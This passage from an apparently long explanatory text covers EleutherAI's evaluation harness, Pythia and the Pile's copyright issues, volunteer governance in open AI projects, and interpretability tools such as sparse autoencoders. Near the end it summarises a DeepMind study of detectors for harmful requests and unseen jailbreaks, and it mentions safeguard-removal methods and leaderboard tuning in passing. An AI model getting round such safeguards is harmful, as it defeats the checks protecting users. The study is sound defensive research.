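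Suppose the question is which gas plants take in from the air for photosynthesis, and the options include "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide". The Harness gives the model the question followed by each option, and records the probability the model assigns to that option's words. If "oxygen" gets 0.35, "carbon" gets 0.30, and "dioxide" gets 0.90 when it follows "carbon", then "carbon dioxide" gets 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The Harness takes the most probable option, "oxygen", as the model's answer and marks it wrong.

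This method puts long answers at a disadvantage because each extra word multiplies the total by another number below 1. One remedy is to divide the logarithm of each answer's probability by the number of words in the answer. That gives −1.05 for "oxygen" and −1.31 ÷ 2 = −0.65 for "carbon dioxide", which is higher, so the model now picks the correct answer. A model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right, can therefore differ on the same questions depending on whether its scores are adjusted for length.

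The layout of the question matters even more. A researcher can compare the probabilities of the full answers, as above, or list the options as A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities of the letters. Biderman and colleagues tried both on ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with full answers and 26.5% with letters, which is about what guessing would get. Mistral-7B, a newer model, did better with letters on ARC Challenge, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% for full answers. Biderman and colleagues write that if letters had been the standard layout in 2020, EleutherAI might well have decided that the Pile was garbage and wasted months looking for the fault.

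The Harness gives each task a default layout, which users can change by editing a configuration file, but it can't determine which layout is right. Version numbers let two teams check that they ran the same test. The Harness also reports a standard error with each score, which matters for small benchmarks. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 164), or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so a two-point lead over another model is weak evidence that the model is better.

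Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Harness to run a public leaderboard. Some developers tuned their models to the exact layout of the leaderboard's questions without making the models more capable.

### Pythia as a record of training

Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the compute for Pythia, and CoreWeave provided some for Pythia's tests. The final models took about one and a half times as many chip-hours as the main training run of GPT-NeoX-20B, and the preliminary version they replaced took roughly as many as the final models. Pythia's largest model is still smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B because the team used the compute to train a set of models that researchers could compare.

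Pythia is a set of 16 models in eight sizes. Biderman and colleagues trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Models trained on the same version processed the same text in the same order, about 2.1 million word fragments per step. The team saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps up to 143,000. They also released a tool that reconstructs the text used at any step.

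Researchers can take a Pythia checkpoint and know exactly which text the model had trained on by then and which text came next, whereas with most models they can examine only the finished version. They can also restart training from a checkpoint with one thing changed, as the team did when it replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the training text.

Another experiment tested whether models memorise more of the text they see late in training. Several of the researchers expected this, since the model would have less time to absorb late text into its general knowledge. The team gave the model the first 32 fragments of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. If order made no difference, memorised sequences would appear at a steady average rate, and the number per batch would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard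 pattern for independent random events. The counts fitted that distribution very well. So a developer cannot keep a model from memorising private text by placing that text at the beginning or end of training. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting it at the beginning, so that the developer can notice any memorisation before paying for the rest of the run.

Researchers also used the checkpoints to find when a known effect appears during training. Language models tend to answer questions better if the relevant names or numbers were common in their training text. In Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this link emerged after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent from the smaller models. Researchers could not have found this timing from finished models alone. The experiment covered only arithmetic and trivia questions.

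### Copyright and the Common Pile

All these projects took their text from the Pile, and much of that text belonged to other people. Presser had made Books3, one of the Pile's sources, from the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and many of the books were under copyright. Gao and colleagues disclosed this. For each source, they recorded whether the text was public, whether they had obtained it within the host's terms of service, and whether the authors had consented, and they counted doubtful cases as "no". Twelve of the 22 sources met all three conditions, and five, including Books3, met neither the terms-of-service condition nor the consent condition.

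They gave two main arguments for using the text anyway. They thought it better to document questionable material than to remove it, since researchers could then leave out whatever didn't suit their work. They also argued that this was fair use under US copyright law because it was non-commercial, transformed the books for a different purpose, and needed the full text to teach models about long documents.

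The argument from non-commercial use is weak. The US Supreme Court held in 1994 that an educational, non-profit purpose does not by itself protect a copier, and companies also used the Pile. Biderman and colleagues name Jurassic-1, a commercial model whose developers had not clearly stated what it was trained on. EleutherAI's researchers got the model to reproduce passages from the Pile, and the developers then confirmed that they had trained it on the dataset. The Pile's documentation helped users choose among its sources, but it did not help authors who objected to the copying itself.

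Copyright holders later demanded that websites take down copies of the Pile under a US copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. These demands threatened the main advantage of open models for research, since nobody can fully repeat an experiment without the training text.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) responded to this problem with *The Common Pile v0.1*, a collection of 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Nine of the 27 authors list EleutherAI as an affiliation, but the three lead authors were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The Mozilla Foundation and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures funded the work, and Canadian and US government programmes supported it.

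The team spent much of its labour checking licences. People often repost copyrighted work under a free licence that they have no right to grant, so the team left out several large collections whose labels it could not trust. It searched web pages for Creative Commons notices and then checked the thousand largest sites by hand. It also selected over 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed 1.1 million videos.

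Kandpal and colleagues first trained small, identical models on several datasets. The model trained on the Common Pile beat the models from three earlier openly licensed collections on every test and beat the Pile model on all but two. A model trained on FineWeb, a modern set of unlicensed web pages, did better than the Common Pile model on most tests.

They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The first was trained on 1 trillion word fragments and beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on programming and academic knowledge but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because personal blogs and hobby sites rarely carry open licences. The second was trained on 2 trillion fragments and performed about as well as the Llama 2 model of the same size. To reach 2 trillion, the team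 repeated some sources up to 16 times, which probably hurt the model's performance.

These results show that openly licensed text was enough to match good small models from 2023, but not the best small models of 2025. Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat Comma on most tests after training on 36 trillion fragments, 18 times as many as the longer Comma run. Some of that difference comes from money, and some from the limited supply of openly licensed text. An open licence is also not quite the same as consent, because many authors chose theirs before anyone was training language models. Some licences require credit to the author, but there is still no reliable way to trace a model's output to the texts that influenced it.

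### Which outputs lasted

EleutherAI's early models were soon outperformed. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, outscored GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC Challenge in both layouts that Biderman and colleagues tried, although it was about a third of the size. A general-purpose model is mainly useful until a better one is available, and EleutherAI could not outspend the companies that had begun releasing their own. When it became a nonprofit institute in early 2023, EleutherAI also concluded that it could now turn to studying large models, since it had trained them only because researchers had no other way to get them.

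The Pile stayed in use longer and was used more widely. Biderman and colleagues list Meta's OPT and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG among the models that used it, so the volunteers' data contributed to frontier models even though their own models were not at the frontier. Kandpal and colleagues still used the Pile as a standard of comparison in 2025.

Unlike EleutherAI's other models, Pythia has not become obsolete as better models appeared, because its benchmark scores were never the reason to use it. The sparse autoencoder work by Cunningham, Riggs and others depended on it. However, Pythia is too small for researchers to use it to study how abilities develop that appear only in much larger models.

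The Harness has lasted because people keep adding new benchmarks and models to it. EleutherAI calls it the standard tool for measuring open models, though it has rivals. Kandpal's team, which included several Harness developers, tested the Comma models with another system, OLMES, to follow an earlier paper's methods.

EleutherAI reports more than 200 papers and over 100 million downloads of its models. Its current research includes work on training data, evaluation, interpretability, and safeguards that still work after someone has downloaded and altered a model.

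## Who decides and who does the work in a group without an employer?

Laurence Golding was bored and chose to clean data for the Pile, a job that took a month and that Golding could have quit at any time. In a company, managers assign such work and can insist on a deadline. EleutherAI's members had to find other ways to decide which projects got the group's chips, whose code went into a release, and what to do when somebody disappeared halfway through a task.

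### From an idea to a release

Most EleutherAI projects begin with a newly published result or a question left over from earlier work, according to Phang and colleagues. One person tries the idea, others join, and the team then asks for shared GPUs and perhaps a channel of its own. Other members read that channel as a sort of newsletter, and some of them fix a bug or explain a method. When the work is finished, the group announces it to the whole server.

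The sparse autoencoder paper took roughly this route. Hoagy Cunningham opened a thread in a channel for community projects, the work moved there, and the topic later got its own channel. Other projects outgrow the server. In January 2021 Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began to reproduce AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists as well as programmers. By June, according to EleutherAI's first-year history, the biology group had grown large enough to move to its own server. The reproduction was still unfinished.

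EleutherAI was easier to join in its early days. *Get Involved*, an old recruiting page, welcomed people of all experience levels and invited them to pick a project. The *Eleuther FAQ* advises newcomers to read the rules, watch for a while, and then introduce themselves or privately message a project's lead. It also refers beginners to other servers.

### Where power lies without membership

EleutherAI has never had a formal membership, so it has no list of people who could vote. Although EleutherAI says its server does not strongly distinguish employees from volunteers, some people can make decisions that others can't.

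Compute matters most, because anyone can run a small experiment but a large one needs the agreement of whoever controls the chips. Connor Leahy's access to Google's TPUs made the first models possible. The CoreWeave deal then committed the group to a particular project, a model the size of GPT-3 with public weights. When Stella Biderman announced the terms to the server, members had already discussed the offer a couple of times and had planned to publish the weights anyway, so most of them may well have wanted the deal. But a member who preferred to use those GPUs for twenty small safety experiments had no obvious way to make that happen. Phang and colleagues give no rule for dividing the chips among projects.

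A volunteer can write an entire new test for the Evaluation Harness, but a maintainer decides whether it goes into the version everyone downloads. A contributor who disagrees can copy the code and publish a rival version, called a fork. This limits maintainers' power, although most users stay with the original. It doesn't limit the power of whoever controls a GPU cluster, because contributors can't copy hardware the way they copy code.

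Moderators can remove people and channels, and they discuss such matters in private. They rarely need to take drastic action. A minor example from 2020 shows how a decision gets made when most members don't take part. The group, then called LibreAI, let members vote on a new name, but few did, so Leahy announced that "we've decided on our new name" and added that a channel the group no longer needed would disappear in a few days.

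People can gain influence by turning up. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, started by watching the server and within about five months was helping to develop GPT-NeoX, writing papers and maintaining the website. Shivanshu Purohit also began as an observer in 2020. When EleutherAI became a nonprofit in 2023, Purohit was one of the three people chosen to run it, along with Biderman and Curtis Huebner, according to *The View from 30,000 Feet*, the group's second retrospective. Neither Hallahan nor Purohit needed a credential to get started, which is an advantage over a university. But they did need free time, and someone with small children and a full-time job will often find that a discussion has ended before they have read it. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported in 2023 that 20 scientists could work for the group full-time. That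 probably widened the gap between them and the people who contribute in their spare time.

### Freeman's argument and a reply

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), the political scientist Jo Freeman described a similar problem in the American women's liberation movement, where many groups refused on principle to have leaders or rules. Freeman argued that no group is structureless. People differ in talent, background and free time, so any group that lasts will develop a pattern of who listens to whom, and its members can choose only whether to write that pattern down.

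If a group doesn't choose who is in charge, a circle of friends usually ends up running it. This can happen without any plotting, because the friends talk outside meetings, trust one another's judgement, and have often settled a question before anyone else hears about it. Newcomers get into the circle by being likeable and available, which has little to do with competence. Freeman noted that people with full-time jobs seldom manage it. The friends may behave responsibly, but the group can't make them, because it never gave them their power and has no procedure for taking it away.

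Freeman acknowledged that informal groups sometimes get things done, under four conditions: the task is narrow and largely determines the schedule, the members are few and have similar backgrounds, they talk constantly, and at least two people can do each job, so nobody is indispensable. The need for constant talk keeps such groups small, because a group of five has 10 pairs of people and a group of 15 has 105. Freeman put the limit at about five people, or 10 to 15 if the group consists of overlapping smaller ones.

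A typical EleutherAI project can meet most of these conditions, since its members share a technical vocabulary and a chat log. It is most likely to fail the last one, because not many volunteers know how to do work such as keeping a training run going on 96 chips. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, had one main developer, Sid Black.

Freeman wanted groups to choose people for specific jobs, make them answerable to those who chose them, rotate the jobs, and share information widely. She also wanted members to have equal access to whatever the work depends on. Her example was a printing press owned by one member's husband, and a donated GPU cluster raises much the same problem.

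Black Rose's *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), an anarchist reply, agrees that elites are a problem but rejects formal structure as the cure. Formal meetings reward aggressive and articulate people, so a group that adopts chairs and procedures may only give titles to the members who already dominate it. In a small group whose members trust one another, people can notice who always wins the argument and who has stopped talking, and do something about it. The reply also warns that political movements burn out their members by demanding too much of their time, which is a danger for research volunteers too.

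I find the reply persuasive about a team of five or ten people.

Trust works less well on a server where several teams want the same GPUs and most people have never met. It can't settle the dispute fairly if some applicants are friends of the person who allocates the GPUs. Freeman's argument also needs adjusting, because people at EleutherAI have two options that members of a women's group in 1972 did not. Newcomers can search the public channels to find out who argued for what, and a dissatisfied team can take its code and leave, though it still has to find its own compute.

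### EleutherAI, LAION and BigScience

Because EleutherAI works in public, a stranger can read months of discussion and then contribute something useful. Phang and colleagues also found that people shared hunches, technical details and failed experiments more freely than researchers usually do, partly because Discord feels like a place for games. The drawbacks are noise and a lack of control over what becomes public. The group can debate for weeks whether to release a model, but it can't vet every message. If someone works out how to remove a model's safeguards and posts the method in a channel, it is public immediately. Phang and colleagues rely on members' judgement to prevent this, and accept that outsiders may also take their ideas.

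LAION's private threads and second server, which Phang and colleagues described in 2022, let organisers discuss a legal worry or a disturbing image without an audience and drop a bad idea before anyone has quoted it. But the discussion is also hidden from outsiders who might have spotted a mistake while it was still easy to fix. An outsider who wants to know why the group made a choice may find only the finished dataset.

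BigScience had far more formal rules than either. It grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two people from the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the resulting 176-billion-parameter language model, the project began after winning a grant of time on that machine. More than 1,200 people registered. In *BigScience* (2022), Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them, about 30%.

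BigScience's chat was on Hugging Face's own Slack and open only by invitation, but its *General introduction to the tools* also lists documents and a forum that anyone on the internet could read, though only participants could write in them. The organisers restricted participation to researchers and people with relevant professional expertise, and warned that the project was a poor place to learn about AI or look for a mentor.

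Participants divided the work among 30 working groups, each with at least one chair. They were supposed to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone who was affected or had relevant expertise before moving on. They also wrote an ethical charter, though few people took part until there was a draft to argue over. The organisers adopted the text through a questionnaire, which left less room for subtle objections but reached people who had no time for ethics meetings.

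The backers of the Jean Zay supercomputer had more power than BigScience's participants. BigScience's *Organization* describes a scientific steering committee of everyone in the project, then about 260 people, whose advice was not binding. A separate committee of people with a stake in Jean Zay could veto, by a two-thirds vote, decisions about how the project used the machine and what data passed through it. This was reasonable for a public facility with other users. As at EleutherAI, power went to those who provided the compute, but BigScience put the arrangement in writing.

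Some informal power remained. Wolf could ask a chair to step down, and the organisers admitted to "a certain degree of arbitrariness" in choosing chairs. When consensus was slow and a deadline was near, Hugging Face often stepped in with its own resources. Two of its employees managed the programme, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without this help.

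BigScience's compute grant gave it a supercomputer for only a limited time, so it had to do much of its data work in parallel. Ideally, a team would first decide how to govern its data, then choose sources, clean the text and analyse it. Akiki and colleagues concede that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model. The larger group brought in lawyers, ethicists and social scientists, and held a week-long event at which 30 legal scholars studied the law on language models in different countries.

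BigScience also chose not to become a legal entity, so employees of technology companies could join as individuals, often without formal approval from their managers. But the project couldn't pay anyone or buy a data licence.

At the end of the project, Akiki and colleagues surveyed the participants, who rated communication within working groups well but communication between groups much lower. People who had joined late found it hard to orient themselves. Most of those who suggested changes wanted more direction. Only 24 people answered, and they were probably among the more committed, so this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that volunteers resented having too many rules.

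### Volunteers who drift away

Volunteers may leave work unfinished whether they organize through a public server or in working groups. The volunteers Phang and colleagues complain about rarely announce that they are quitting, so the people waiting can't tell whether someone has left or is just slow, and nobody reassigns the task. EleutherAI's early projects were famous enough to attract replacements, but an obscure project can't count on that.

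In BigScience, if nobody else in a working group was active, the chair had to complete a bare-bones version of the group's task. For the dataset groups, that could mean gathering text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The result would be worse than planned, but the people training the model would have something to train it on.

Paul Scotti leads volunteer projects at MedARC, a medical AI group that works on Discord. In his 2025 guide, *How to structure open science collaborations online*, he recommends a committed lead who would be doing the project anyway, such as a doctoral student writing a thesis on it. The lead should do more of the research than anyone else and post each result immediately, because volunteers tend to assume that a quiet project has been abandoned. Only the lead approves changes to the main version of the code.

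A newcomer to a MedARC project silently watches the next group video call and then gets a small trial task, such as copying the code and reproducing one analysis. Scotti advises against giving newcomers private tutorials or any access to shared compute until they have finished the task. This saves research time that could otherwise go to teaching people who never return, though it sounds unfriendly. The task also doesn't depend on credentials, so a self-taught programmer can pass it as easily as a professor.

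Scotti gives urgent tasks to people who have already proved reliable, which often means the lead, and is happy to have two volunteers do the same important job. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a paper needs five pieces of work, each from a different volunteer, and it will miss its deadline if any one of them is late. Assume also that volunteers succeed or fail independently of one another:

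- if each volunteer has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the paper is on time with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%
- with two such volunteers on every piece, each piece has a 1 − 0.4² = 84% chance, and the paper 0.84⁵, or about 42%
- with one proven person on each piece, who finishes on time 95% of the time, the paper has a 0.95⁵ chance, or about 77%

Assigning two people to each piece of work helps a great deal, but reliable people help more, and the project needs half as many of them. In practice, duplication helps less than calculated here, because two students may both disappear in the same exam week. Needing fewer pieces also helps. With three pieces instead of five, even volunteers who each have a 60% chance of finishing on time would all do so 22% of the time. Scotti therefore wants each project to aim for one paper on one question, with the smallest set of experiments that could answer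 it, and to postpone even interesting tangents.

A MedARC lead sets the goal, assigns the important work and controls the code. Freeman might approve of giving a named person a definite job, but would ask who chose the lead and how the volunteers could replace a bad one. They probably can't if the project started as somebody's thesis. Their main protection is that they can leave, which gives the lead a reason to treat them well but does little for someone who has already put in three months of work.

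The guide's evidence comes mainly from two papers about MindEye, a system that reconstructs the picture a person is looking at from a scan of their brain activity. Both appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, with Scotti as first author. Scotti does not compare this work with similar projects run differently, and MedARC was only starting to apply the full set of rules to its other work when the guide came out. Stability AI also provided generous compute in MindEye's early phases. When that support paused, the volunteers went back to their own machines and collaboration slowed dramatically, even though the project still had a committed lead.

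## How do open interpretability communities turn shared tools and problem lists into findings?

Volunteers who study interpretability depend less on donated compute than MedARC did, because they examine models that others have already trained, and many of their experiments fit on a single graphics card. Neel Nanda, who wrote the interpretability library TransformerLens, argues in its introduction that a person with a small model and an online notebook can solve important open problems.

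Small models are worth studying because some of their behaviour has a definite internal mechanism. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bottle of milk to", the model tends to continue with "Mary". Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research traced this behaviour to particular components. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, some suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

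### The shared tools

After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, Nanda found plenty of public software for training and running models but very little for looking inside them, and wrote TransformerLens in 2022. Its main features follow Garcon, a tool that Anthropic's researchers had built for themselves.

TransformerLens records a model's activations, the numbers that each component computes while processing a text, and lets the user change them. To find which components affect whether the model answers "Mary" or "John", a researcher can run it on the sentence above and then on a version in which Mary gives the milk, so that the right answer is "John". They then rerun the first sentence with one component's activations replaced by those from the second. If the answer shifts towards "John", that component helps determine the answer. Researchers call this method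 activation patching.

Another library, nnsight, does a similar job on almost any model written in PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework. It can also send experiments to NDIF, a US research service that keeps large open-weight models running, so a student can edit the activations of a model far too large to run on their laptop. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a collaboration between NDIF and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing what researchers have found inside models.

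Most of what people browse on Neuronpedia comes from sparse autoencoders, the networks that Cunningham, Riggs and others used to re-express a model's activity as a few patterns, called features, from a long list. SAELens is a library for training and loading these networks. Neuronpedia gives each feature a page with the texts that activate it most strongly. The site's owners made its code public in March 2025, along with 4 terabytes of data, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

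Nobody can read tens of thousands of these pages, so EleutherAI's Delphi library automates the work. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation, such as "words about astronomy". A second model uses the explanation to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the explanation is scored by how accurate those predictions are.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia ran existing explanation software on an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The software produced accurate but useless labels like "snippets of code", which fit all of the model's input. Getting more specific labels, like "for loop and its iterable", required writing a new explainer.

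These tools need steady upkeep, and very few people do it. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that maintainers used to rewrite each new kind of model inside the library, so support lagged behind the field and any difference from the original code could cause bugs. The new version wraps the original code and needs only an adapter that identifies the model's parts. It launched with support for 48 model architectures, compared with about two dozen families for version 2.0.

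Bryce Meyer did most of the design work on the interpretability library TransformerLens. Meyer requested $10,000 on Manifund for two months of work (*TransformerLens bridge funding*). Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months and declared a conflict of interest as the library's creator. A supporter counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library. When Meyer needed to step back, Jonah Larson, a former colleague, took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. Many users depended on one or two people, as with OpenSSL, though a fault in TransformerLens would damage research rather than security.

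### Two lists of open problems

Newcomers who have working tools still need a research question. In December 2022, Nanda published a long list of small ones in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means working out the algorithm a model has learned, rather than just which inputs affect its answers. One problem on the list is how a model abbreviates "Ringmaster Friendship Union" to "RFU", and another is how it adds two-digit numbers.

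In March 2023, Jay Bailey, who had been reading the list, posted a *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that people could sort the problems by difficulty, avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. A second public table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, grades the problems from A to D and has columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help.

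The best available count of how many problems people took up comes from a prediction market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Twelve problems had existing work in July 2023, and 29 did at the start of 2025. The market's creator divided 29 by 200 to get 14.5%. But Nanda's list contained more than 200 problems, and the public table has 339 rows, which makes the share about 9%.

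Both percentages measure something weaker than solving a problem, since a single blog post could count as existing work. They also leave out work that nobody added to the table. Another rough measure is the number of sign-ups. The table shows 12 from eight named people, one of whom made five. The last is from April 2024.

The main use of Nanda's list may have been to help people enter the field, rather than to get every problem solved. Apollo Research wrote in its own later list of projects that Nanda's had been very useful for newcomers, but that after a year and a half researchers no longer considered many of its ideas to be at the frontier. A newcomer could still learn a lot from working on an old problem, while adding little to the field.

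*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) shares its title with the public table but was written mostly for established researchers and funders. According to the announcement of the same name, Apollo Research combined the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The paper covers how to improve the methods and apply them to practical goals, as well as the social and political questions around the field. Its problems could occupy whole teams for years, so a table of finished work would not be very informative.

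### How a sparse autoencoder works

GPT-2 small processes text in 12 layers. For each word fragment it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that list. A sparse autoencoder converts the list, x, into about 25,000 feature values, nearly all of them zero. It then uses those values to compute a reconstruction of the list, x̂. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

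loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part is a penalty on the feature values f, which can't be negative. The researcher chooses λ to set the strength of the penalty.

If x is a single positive number and the reconstruction is just one feature's value, f, the loss is (x − f)² plus the penalty λf. The best value of f is x − λ/2, or zero if x is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a signal of 3 gives a feature value of 2.5, and a signal of 0.4 gives zero. The penalty removes weak signals, but it also makes strong ones too small. A larger λ therefore leaves fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

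This formula has no term that favors features people can understand. Researchers hope that making the autoencoder describe each activation with only a few features will lead it to learn the same concepts the model uses.

### From one release to a shared library

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released 12 sparse autoencoders, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small (*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom 2024). Bloom, a former computational biologist, did the work in the MATS mentoring programme under Nanda and Arthur Conmy, with grants from donors on Manifund and from Lightspeed Grants. A week earlier, training a single autoencoder had taken 20 hours and perhaps $10 on one graphics card. Bloom trained each one in 3 hours by using fewer features and less text. At the same hourly rate, that is about $1.50 each, or $18 for all 12.

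Anthropic's advice helped make this possible. Autoencoders often have dead features, which never become active. Ordinary training can't revive them because a feature that is always zero gets no signal about how to improve. Anthropic had published a technique called ghost gradients, which nudges dead features towards the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

By the day after the post went up, a reader had spotted a mistake in Bloom's version of the trick. Bloom ran new tests and found that the trick had not worked as intended, but that the autoencoders were still quite good. Using fewer features had reduced the number of dead ones anyway, which had hidden the mistake.

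Bloom also measured how much GPT-2 small's predictions worsened when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The replacement raised the model's prediction error from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. Another researcher tried to reproduce this for two layers and got 5.95 for one where Bloom had reported 3.33. Logan Riggs traced the difference to passage length. Bloom had trained and tested the autoencoders on passages of 128 tokens (word fragments), and they did much worse on longer ones.

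Even the original figures looked less impressive after a reader pointed out that an increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. The comparison is loose because the two model families use different text, but Bloom agreed that the results were good only compared with earlier ones.

People found these errors because they wanted to use the autoencoders, and they could check the claims quickly because the weights and code were public.

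Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, soon loaded thousands of the features from every layer onto the site. The set is still labeled "res-jb", for "residuals by Joseph Bloom". Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists it alongside later releases for the same model from Apollo Research, OpenAI and others. Bloom's training code, described in the original post as "pretty crazy right now", grew into SAELens, which Bloom and David Chanin came to maintain together. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer removed the library's own sparse autoencoder code and referred users to SAELens.

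### Are sparse autoencoders useful in practice?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of detectors for harmful requests, a task that matters outside interpretability. Some of these requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

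The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the prompt counts as harmful. A probe needs labelled examples but no autoencoder. It was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

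Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoders did worse. The model may not have represented harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a good autoencoder would not find one. But a linear probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the real activations, which suggests the reconstruction lost relevant information.

The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, for example with brackets at the end, so a detector could have learned to recognize the formatting instead of the harmfulness. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could check data for such flaws about as well. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes the results as substantially more negative than those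 they had posted a few months earlier. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the Smith and Kantamneni studies, so the two are not fully independent.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a different group (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later created artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This test is more direct than the one with harmful prompts, although real models may not be built like the artificial data.

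Smith and colleagues moved most of their effort to other methods and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders. They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for exploring strange behaviour when researchers do not yet know what to look for. A probe can't do that, because someone must first label examples of what it should detect.

Shared tools may have encouraged the over-investment in sparse autoencoders. With SAELens and Neuronpedia, a newcomer could train a slightly different autoencoder, show that it reconstructed activations better with fewer active features, and publish every feature on a website. Finding out whether the better reconstruction helped anybody was harder and less rewarding. It is hard to know how much the tools mattered, because well-known papers from Anthropic were also drawing people to the method. Google DeepMind had also released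 Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders.

The method remains popular with newcomers. Of the nine interpretability projects in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* for 2026, at least four involve sparse autoencoders, and two of those examine the method itself. One investigates why two studies reached different conclusions about whether autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same features. If they don't, at least some of the features probably reflect the training run more than the model. Chanin has also added a test to SAELens with 16,000 artificial features, so that people who invent a variant can check its results against known answers.

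### Open circuit tracing

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for graphing how one feature leads to another in open-weight models, which a list of features does not show. A user types in a prompt and gets a graph of the features that contributed to the model's next word.

The method replaces part of each layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts that part's output instead of reconstructing its input. It records the transcoder's errors as a separate term and holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the library, explains that one feature's direct effect on another is then linear, so the library can calculate it exactly.

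Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If a "Dallas" feature has a value of 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to a "Texas" feature, the arrow between them gets a weight of 0.6. Another arrow may lead from "Texas" to the answer "Austin". The researcher can then turn down the "Texas" feature and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely. This check is needed because the graph describes a replacement model, which may not work quite like the original. The graphs are also incomplete. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* included at most the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs did not fit well in memory.

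Other groups have since filled some of the gaps. Lin and colleagues report that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University extended the method to attention, so a graph can also show why one position draws on another. The extension works on Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training transcoders whose features can affect several later layers.

Individuals have also contributed. Michael J. Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning, wrote a program that looks for small recurring patterns in the graphs, a technique from systems biology. Zach Goldfine built a tool that helps AI coding agents replicate published papers while he was still taking an online course in interpretability. He used it to produce a draft replication, on six open-weight models, of an Anthropic paper. Lin and colleagues note that such a project now often takes a few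 dollars and a well-written prompt, though somebody still has to check whether the agent tested the right thing.

### How much comes from the labs

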